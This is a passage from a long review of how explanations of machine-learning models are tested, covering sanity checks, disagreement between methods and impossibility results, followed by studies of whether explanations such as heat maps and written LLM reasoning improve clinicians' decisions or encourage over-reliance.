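Each ranking easily beats random order when the test uses the same reference applicant as the ranking. With the other reference, the ranking against B does about as well as random order, and the ranking against A does worse than random order. Both rankings are exact, so a ranking may fail only because the test and the explanation used different references. Using the same reference for both avoids this problem but makes the test easier to pass, because the Shapley calculation already substitutes that reference's values.

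Images have the same problem. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a paper on detecting floods in radar images, notes that attributions computed by covering parts of an image change with how the parts are covered. A network also hasn't been trained on X-rays with grey squares on them, so its score may change because the image is unlike its training images. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing patches with a blurred copy of the same area.

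Another version of the test, called remove and retrain, trains a new model without the top-ranked inputs and measures how much accuracy falls. The 2026 *Position* paper on stability reports that many popular explanation methods did no better than random rankings on this test. But the new model may rely on different inputs from the original. If the lender's file contains a duplicate of the missed-payments column, a retrained model can use the duplicate and lose no accuracy, even though the original model relied on the removed column. Outsiders usually can't run this version because they can't retrain the model.

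### Randomise the model's weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back. After each step, they made a new heat map and compared it with the original.

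The maps of the plain slopes and the Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map whatever the weights were. So did Guided Grad-CAM, whose finer map had picked out the tiger cat's stripes. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained network. A crisp outline of a lung could therefore reassure a radiologist even if it contained no information about the diagnosis.

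With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, but someone looking at the picture would have missed that change.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network to memorise randomly shuffled labels. If a saliency map for a CT scan looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

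Binder and colleagues agree that explanations should depend on the model's weights, but they show that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. Methods score well when their maps change after the weights are randomised, so pure noise gets an excellent score because two random maps have little in common. A faithful method can also lose points when only the later layers are randomised. If the intact earlier layers ignore a patch of background, a faithful map should ignore it both before and after, and this similarity lowers the score. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on tests that remove the inputs marked as important.

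The result also depends on how similarity is measured. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a network and compared a new method's maps from before and after. The rank correlation between them was about 1.00, which suggests no change, but a measure of visual structure fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. It is probably best to treat this check as pass or fail, randomise every layer, and investigate any map that stays similar.

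### Plant a known rule

The most direct check is to build a case where the right explanation is known. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a correct heat map should highlight that object. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this test, so guided backpropagation's failure in tests with randomised weights does not mean that it fails on every task.

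A lender can do the same with simulated applicants by writing a formula for who defaults, training a model on the results, and checking whether the explanations identify the factors in the formula. The small credit network also provides a test case. Missed payments had no effect on the score of the approved customer with utilisation of 0.5 and missed payments of 0.3, so a correct method should give them exactly zero when it compares that customer with applicant A.

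The validator should set the pass mark before seeing the results. For example, *AllotNet* (2026) presents an interpretable model of how people allocate humanitarian aid. Before the model was trained on a synthetic population, the paper set a minimum rank correlation of 0.85 between the planted and recovered importance of seven criteria, with the same three criteria at the top of both rankings. It also states that the eight coded checks, all of which passed, do not cover every conclusion in its specification.

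A failed check doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong, because the model may not have learned the planted rule. The validator can check whether it did by changing the planted factor and seeing if the score changes. A method that passes by finding a simple planted rule may still miss a complicated one in the lender's real model.

### When methods disagree

Validators often run several methods on the same decision and get different explanations. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 had often seen this happen. The interviewees generally compared the top inputs, their order, and the direction in which each pushed the score, rather than the numbers, because LIME coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales.

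The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The table shows them for the refused applicant's two sets of Shapley values, one computed against A and the other against B. The first four measures use only the top two inputs.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of top inputs in common | 0.50 |
| Rank agreement | share in common and in the same position | 0 |
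| Sign agreement | share in common and pushing the same way | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | share in common, in the same position and pushing the same way | 0 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the whole order, from −1 to 1 | −0.50 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs in the same order | 0.33 |

They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit data, which had 20 inputs instead of 7. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

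For images, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored regions or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of a photograph. For single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001.

More recent studies have found similar disagreement in lending and medicine. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs for a credit-risk model but ordered them quite differently. LIME's top input, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A lender that printed four reasons could give different ones depending on which method it used. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the rank correlation between any two of SHAP,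 LIME and permutation importance was at most 0.11.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. Permutation importance, for example, measures how much accuracy falls when someone shuffles an input's values across all patients, not how much that input contributed to one patient's score. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) traces the conflicts to methods approximating the model in different ways. It recommends methods that would recover the model exactly if the model were as simple as the explanation. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that asking which method is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers. That seems right when both methods are calculated exactly, but a method's result can also be wrong because of a bug or too few samples.

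Correlated inputs can make it impossible for one ranking of importance to be true of every model. Suppose a card balance and its utilisation carry nearly the same information, and two equally accurate models rely on different ones. A ranking that is the same for both models must be wrong about one, unless it leaves the two inputs unordered. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this. A lender can avoid choosing between the two inputs by grouping them, which it should do for a notice anyway.

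People often settle conflicts between explanations by habit. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When the explanations differed, participants most often chose one because of the method's theory or recency (33%) or because it matched their intuition (32%). They chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the conflicts that involved it. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful. The study's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, comes from these 14 people.

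When methods conflict, a better response is to look more closely at the model. *XALIGN* (2026) takes this approach with German credit data, where methods broadly agreed about loan length and size but sometimes disagreed about the direction of other effects. *XALIGN* also treats agreement as a sign that an explanation is robust. Agreement is a reasonable first guide, but two methods that use the same misleading reference applicant can agree and both mislead.

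### What one explanation can rule out

An explanation can pass every check and still give the reader almost no information about other cases. Günther and colleagues formally define what makes an explanation informative. Their definition starts with what the reader already knows about the model, for example that it is a decision tree with at most five levels. F is the set of all models that fit this description. Learning that the applicant's score is 0.72 narrows F to F_predict, the models that give this score. The explanation narrows F_predict to F_explain, the models that would produce both the same score and the same explanation.

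Now draw a random sample S of other applicants and consider every pattern of scores that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that it eliminates at least one pattern:

Pr(F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that every pattern on the left is also on the right, but not the reverse. Ruling out a few models is not enough to meet this condition. For example, a decision tree's score is flat except where it jumps at a cut-off, so its slope is almost always zero. Learning that the slope is zero at the applicant's position rules out trees with a cut-off exactly there, but a tree with a cut-off a tiny distance away could still give the sampled applicants any scores that were possible before.

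Two models illustrate the problem for smooth scores. One is the small credit network. The other is

risk = 0.72 + 0.1·sin(10(u − 0.9)) + 0.6(m − 0.8) − 0.4(i − 0.4)

with the sine in radians. At the refused applicant's position, both models give a risk of 0.72 and slopes of 1 for utilisation, 0.6 for missed payments and −0.4 for income. An explanation made from these slopes is therefore identical for both. Here are the risks if the applicant reduces utilisation and nothing else changes.

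| Utilisation | Small credit network | Wavy model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

At a utilisation of 0.6, the network would approve the loan and the wavy model would refuse it. The wavy model never approves this applicant, however much debt they repay, because the risk it predicts never drops below 0.62. The explanation is true of both models, so the applicant can't tell from it which one the lender uses.

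Neither model's slope for utilisation is ever steeper than 1, so a limit on steepness would not tell the models apart. The reader needs a limit on how quickly the slope can change. Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for four types of explanation.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | any smooth function, even with limited steepness | both the steepness and how fast it changes are limited |
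| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchors (if–then rules) with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactuals found by a search | a tree of any depth, or any smooth function | the tree's depth is limited, or steepness is limited and the counterfactual's score is given |

A counterfactual is always informative if it is the closest possible case with a different decision, because every closer case then gets the same decision as the applicant. But software usually searches for a close case without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

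The result for SHAP is surprising because SHAP values depend on the model's behaviour far from the applicant, but only through the average score and the scores of cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can isolate each of the other sampled applicants in a tiny region, give them any scores, and still produce the same SHAP values. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K regions, so it cannot do this once the sample is large enough.

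SHAP is also uninformative for additive models whose curves can be trees of any depth, even though it correctly reports each input's contribution. Each contribution is one point on a curve that can be arbitrarily jagged, so it does not show how the contribution would change if the input changed. Publishing the whole curve does show this, which is a good reason to prefer an interpretable model that people can inspect in full.

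These theorems concern what a reader can rule out with certainty. Few lenders would deliberately train a model as wavy as the one above, so an applicant might reasonably guess that paying down debt will help. But that guess relies on an assumption about the lender's model that the explanation does not support. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to future work.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

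People who use attributions usually have a narrower question, such as whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to answer it. Their theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference in score between the case and its reference. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's curve.

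To see why, suppose a model uses only utilisation, and gives the applicant a risk of 0.72 and the reference a risk of 0.10. A complete method has to attribute the whole difference of 0.62 to utilisation. This attribution depends only on the two end points, so it is the same whether the risk is rising or falling with utilisation at the applicant's position.

For the general result, Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a test for some behaviour of the model. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. If the model could be any moderately complex network, then in the worst case

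specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A reader who detects the behaviour 80% of the time when it is present can therefore count on correctly ruling it out at most 20% of the time when it is absent. Someone who ignored the attribution and randomly guessed "present" 80% of the time would do just as well.

A worst-case theorem might not matter for networks trained on real data, so the researchers tested some. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one on credit approval) and three of images. To find the right answers, they changed one input at a time and ran the network again. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at finding which direction to move an input and whether the input mattered locally. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method did badly on images.

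Plain slopes do well when the change is small enough, because they measure exactly how the score responds to a tiny change.

The practical remedy is to test the model directly, which anyone with access can do by changing an input many times and recording the scores. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of networks that respond to a group of ten pixels, with no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how steeply the network's output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Checking one or two inputs for a refused applicant takes far fewer runs, and it answers the applicant's question better than an attribution would.

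### Explanations that hide what a model does

A lender with something to hide could exploit the same weaknesses that affect honest attempts to explain a model. Günther and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers manipulated explanations, including one in which they designed models whose explanations always looked harmless.

One weakness of some explanation methods is that they score unrealistic records. Suppose a lender's file stores missed payments in two columns that always match for real applicants. A SHAP calculation that breaks correlations also scores records in which the columns differ. No real applicant has such a record, so a developer could change the model's behaviour there, and with it the explanations, without altering any actual decision. Günther and colleagues prove a version of this in which all the real data lie on a line and SHAP values give no information about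 how the model treats real cases.

An outside auditor who receives only a set of decisions and explanations would struggle to notice a misleading explanation, because each explanation may correctly report what the method calculated. To catch one, the auditor needs to know how the model treats similar applicants, and with forty inputs the set may contain hardly any such applicants. Collecting more explanations does not necessarily help.

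Auditors can test a model much more effectively if they can run it on cases they choose. An auditor who suspects that postcode affects decisions can change it on real applications, keep the rest of each record realistic, and compare the results. This test does not rely on the lender's explanations, but it can miss effects that appear only in combinations nobody tried, so access to the weights and training records would also help.

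### Debugging and guarantees

Explanations can still help with debugging. A developer can treat one as a suggestion about what to test, so a misleading one mostly wastes time. For example, after the heat maps pointed to side markers on COVID-19 X-rays, the researchers swapped the markers and measured the effect. Günther and colleagues also accept explanations as a useful guide for exploring data and finding errors in code, but they object to relying on them alone where people expect a dependable account of the model's behavior.

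For those uses, a lender or hospital can issue the explanation with a guarantee about the model. In the small credit network, the slope for utilisation stays at exactly 1 while utilisation is between 0.5 and 1 and the refused applicant's other inputs stay the same. The lender could therefore truthfully guarantee something weaker, that the slope in this range changes by no more than 1 for each unit of utilisation. Starting from a risk of 0.72 and a slope of 1, a cut in utilisation of *d* must then give a risk between

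0.72 − d − d²/2 and 0.72 − d + d²/2

If the applicant reduces utilisation from 0.9 to 0.6, *d* is 0.3 and the risk must be between 0.375 and 0.465. The whole range is below the cutoff of 0.5, so the applicant knows that this change would get them the loan if nothing else about them changed and the lender's rules stayed the same. This guarantee isn't possible for the wavy model, because its slope falls from 1 to about −1 over the same distance.

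The lender has to prove the guarantee from the model's structure or build the model so that the guarantee holds, because testing a few applicants would not establish it. Limiting the depth of trees is simple, and developers can also train neural networks with a fixed limit on their steepness. A limit may reduce accuracy, and the lender can measure this loss in the same way as the loss from choosing an interpretable model. The limit also has to be tight enough to be useful. If the slope could change by 10 for each unit of utilisation, the same calculation would allow any risk from −0.03 to 0.87 at a utilisation of 0.6, and the applicant still would not know whether to pay down the card.

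## Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not help patients. Clinicians might ignore it, misread it, or find it so reassuring that they stop checking the model's advice. To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to give clinicians cases to decide and count how many they get right.

### Designing a fair test

Many studies compare clinicians who get a model's advice and an explanation with clinicians who get neither. If the first group does better, the advice could account for the whole difference, so a fair test needs a third group that sees the advice alone. The test also needs to include some wrong advice, because an explanation that only makes clinicians more likely to follow the model will look helpful whenever the model is right.

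In this invented example, three equally skilled groups of radiologists each decide whether 100 scans show a tumour. The model is right about 80 of the scans and wrong about the other 20.

| | No AI | AI advice alone | AI advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the model when it is right (80 scans) | 56 | 64 | 72 |
| Agree with the model when it is wrong (20 scans) | 6 | 10 | 14 |
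| Correct decisions (100 scans) | 70 | 74 | 78 |

The explanation added four correct decisions, but only because the model's advice was right much more often than wrong. Radiologists who saw the explanation agreed with the model more often whether it was right or wrong. Suppose another hospital has older scanners, and the model is right about only 60 scans in 100. If the radiologists there follow right and wrong advice at the same rates, they will get 68 scans right with the advice alone and 66 with the explanation, against 70 with no AI. At these rates, the explanation helps only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. An explanation that helped people judge the advice would raise the figures in the first row and lower those in the second.

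Clinicians who agree with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it, as the radiologists without AI did on six scans. To distinguish this from over-reliance, researchers can ask for one decision before showing the advice and another afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026), a review, recommends recording both decisions along with the model's output. Researchers can then measure how often clinicians who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often those who started out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Ideally both rates would be close to 100%, and a low second rate means over-reliance.

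Asking clinicians how much they trust the system is no substitute for measuring the accuracy of their decisions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the system's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the system on, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and their confidence did not depend on whether the system was right.

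### Heat maps and deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known test with wrong AI advice in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. According to Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research*, each clinician first assessed two cases without AI and then six with it. Three of the six included predictions from a standard model and three from a biased one.

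The researchers trained the biased models to make particular mistakes. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which clearly showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features such as low bone density. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the clinicians were around 73% accurate without AI. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

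| Model | Advice alone | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.0 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models, and Healthcare Dive reports that the recovery was not statistically significant. To use the map as a warning, a clinician working through a case had to notice that it highlighted bone, remember that bone density declines with age, and infer that the model was using age as a shortcut. Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, so most had no particular reason to look for bias.

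A better heat map might not have helped. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical scores reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation method cannot have caused this result.

Wrong advice can do far more damage than it did in Jabbour's study. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They were given suggested ratings, without explanations, that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced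 readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A real product might be wrong less often, but radiologists would then have less reason to keep checking it.

### Written reasoning for radiologists

The strongest recent result in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and asked them all to diagnose the same 20 cases from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Three groups got advice from GPT-4, a language model much weaker than current ones, and the researchers did not correct its mistakes.

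| What the radiologists saw | Radiologists | Cases with correct advice | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | | |
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points, not significant |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 30 | 13 of 20 listed first, 16 of 20 listed at all | 2.5 points, not significant |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points |

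Radiologists who saw the written reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Because the groups were small, the true difference could plausibly be from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

A more awkward problem is that the reasoning group also got better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75% otherwise. One case in 20 can add up to 5 points to a radiologist's score, which could explain a good part of the 7.2-point difference. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. Written reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and its explanation were correct. But when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. Radiologists scored 89.6% on those cases with a bare diagnosis,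 94.0% with written reasoning and 95.8% with the list of five. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the AI's help made a larger difference.

The researchers conclude that written reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this if the reasoning is compared with a list of five diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the justification was correct, while those who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time. But radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis followed wrong ones 25.0% to 30.6% of the time, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have made radiologists any better at catching mistakes than no reasoning.

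GPT-4 alone also outscored every group of radiologists, so anything that makes radiologists agree with the model more often will probably raise their accuracy, as in the invented example.

The quality of the reasoning hardly mattered either. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it contained errors. Perhaps they did not read the reasoning closely, or perhaps they recognised the correct diagnosis and saw no need to dispute the reasoning.

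A hospital deciding whether to switch on step-by-step reasoning may not care whether the benefit comes from better advice or from the explanation, since it gets both. To learn whether *reading* the reasoning helps, researchers could have the model reason about every case but hide the text from half the radiologists, so that both groups get the same diagnoses. This would work even if the text did not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

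### Smaller gains for dermatologists and diabetes doctors

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) showed 76 dermatologists the same predictions with and without explanations. The dermatologists sorted 16 images into melanomas and harmless moles. The explanations named the visual features behind each prediction and highlighted where they appeared. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles identified correctly, rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations.

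This gain was statistically significant but amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 22 did the same and 20 did worse, so the average gain is a poor guide to what any one dermatologist can expect. The 20 worse results don't show that explanations harmed anyone, because with only 16 images each, some dermatologists would have done worse by chance.

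The order of the test is a bigger concern, because every dermatologist diagnosed the images first with plain advice and then again with explanations. The second attempt might have gone better anyway. The researchers cite evidence that doctors are bad at recognising medical images they have seen before, but the dermatologists could still have improved through practice at the task. Starting half the participants with the explanations would have dealt with the problem. Among the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye-tracking device instead of a webcam, the gain was 2.3 points and not statistically significant, which may only reflect the smaller group.

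*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and explains them with a relative of Shapley values that also scores pairs of inputs. Junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately with the system's help. Senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, but both groups said they felt more confident.

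Three specialists reviewed the explanations in that study, and the team added medical constraints to the calculation until the explanations agreed with medical common sense. This should make the explanations easier to accept, but if the network had learned something medically absurd, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia models, the constraints could hide it from doctors.

Inexperienced people seem to benefit most from good advice and be most easily misled by bad advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues that compared several kinds of explanation. Lay people showed more automation bias (accepting automated advice uncritically), while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. A hospital that tests a system only on its senior consultants could therefore underestimate both the benefits and the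 risks for its junior staff.

### What the imaging studies add up to

For each outcome, Ud Din and colleagues counted how many of the 51 imaging studies in their review reported a positive effect, leaving out studies that measured the outcome only indirectly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
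| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On this count, explanations improved decisions in 23 of 34 studies. That probably overstates their effect, because some of the improvements came more from the AI's advice than from the explanation. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI advice and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The review counts this study as positive, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes of mind that the explanations prompted were wrong.

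Most of the studies were also small, with ten clinicians or fewer in 33 of the 51, and the reviewers judged only eight to have a low risk of bias. Three of those eight had discouraging results for diagnostic decisions. One is the neurosurgery study. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. In the third, doctors in a working emergency department were given a model with heat maps, and their diagnoses did not change.

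Publication bias may have inflated the count further, since researchers can easily abandon a ten-person study that finds nothing and publish one that finds a large improvement. Statistical checks for this bias compare effect sizes across studies, but these studies were too different for the reviewers to combine. Spitzer and colleagues registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to leave an unwelcome result unreported.

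Evidence from outside medicine is not much more encouraging. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite a meta-analysis that found AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes one exception, a study that deliberately gave clinicians both right and wrong recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones.

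The kind of explanation may affect how much it helps clinicians. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and their accuracy and their judgement of when to trust the model improved. Both designs make clinicians compare alternatives, which could explain the improvements. The studies included only 26 clinicians in total, so they justify larger experiments but not yet buying a product.

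The top three rows of the table mainly record what clinicians said about explanations, which can differ greatly from what they did. When researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of output, the doctors often understood less than they thought. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians to review predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. The clinicians liked SHAP best for its simplicity. They knew that some predictions were wrong, but not that half of them were, and they agreed with 86% on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted about 72% of the wrong ones. The study had no group without explanations, so the clinicians might have agreed just as often without them. Some may also have reasonably disagreed with the hospital's original decisions, which the researchers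 used as the right answers.

### Premise or reassurance?

An explanation is a premise, in Simon's sense, if its content can change the clinician's decision. If clinicians accept advice more readily when it comes with any explanation, whatever the content, the explanation is only reassurance.

Eye-tracking gives some evidence that explanations reassure doctors rather than help them check the AI's advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) had doctors assess six simulated sepsis patients in a mock intensive care unit and prescribe the next hour's fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe, but Ud Din and colleagues report that the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations in those cases than when the advice was safe. If the doctors had been using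 the explanations to check the advice, they should have looked at them more when it was unsafe.

Dermatologists in the melanoma study looked harder when they disagreed with the model. With plain advice, their eyes stopped at an average of 19.6 points when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. Disagreement made a similar difference in both conditions, so the extra looking may have had little to do with the explanations. Eye-tracking also can't show whether someone was testing an explanation or just trying to understand it.

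*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer with passages from medical sources, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 64.6% of the cases where the model was wrong.

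These averages conceal a large difference, which depended on whether the physician thought that at least one cited passage supported the model's answer.

| | A citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Started out wrong and switched to correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Started out right and resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

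The physicians clearly relied on the citations, or at least on their impression of them. They almost always resisted wrong advice when the sources looked irrelevant, but gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source looked supportive. They often failed to notice when a passage discussed the right disease without establishing the answer.

The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which citations looked supportive. Physicians also rated the citations after seeing the model's answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, so the ratings may partly be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. The study also had no group that saw the answers without citations, so the sources' share of the overall gain is unknown.

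Mishra and colleagues found that people can also take agreement between an AI's assessments as a sign that it is right. They asked 240 non-clinicians to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants could see the separate assessments from each source. Participants followed the AI more often when the two assessments agreed, although it was right 75% of the time either way. A radiologist might make the same mistake with a system that combines a scan and a patient's notes.

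Clinicians can use AI advice as a starting point for their own reasoning even when it comes without an explanation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases in which the model was often wrong. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made the best choice 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the recommendation would have been best only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment close to the recommended one but better. Recording only whether physicians agreed with the model would not have revealed this.

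Seven of the 158 participants who left comments wrote that the advice had made them think harder or reconsider the case, and five of those seven had seen the single recommendation. One felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." But so few comments are weak evidence, and physicians with the recommendation did not do significantly better than physicians without AI, who scored 47.1%.

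To test whether clinicians reason from an explanation's content or are just reassured by having one, researchers could keep the advice the same and change only the explanation. Some clinicians would see the real explanation, some would see one taken from another patient, and some would see none. If the borrowed explanation persuaded clinicians as well as the real one, the explanation's content would not be what persuaded them. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar experiment for citations. They also cite a finding that people trusted a language model's answers more when the answers had citations, even randomly chosen ones. The participants were not experts, and the study measured self-reported trust, so it is unclear whether doctors' decisions would show the same effect.

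### Evidence from live care

Written cases leave out interruptions, fatigue and the chance to examine the patient. Only four of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review tested explanations in real or nearly real clinical work, and none of the 51 was a randomised controlled trial.

In the 2020 emergency department study, 45 physicians read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. They did not change their diagnoses when given an accurate model's advice with Grad-CAM heat maps. Another study, of ultrasound scans for narrowed neck arteries, reported significantly better diagnosis at three centres, but the review's account does not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the model's advice. In a third study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of pregnancy scans useful in about 75% of cases, which is encouraging but reflects only their opinion.

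Live scanning also makes the model's accuracy depend on the operator, who controls the images it receives. Experiments with ready-made images avoid this problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a test in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with AI support. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. If the image is poor, an explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help the clinician.

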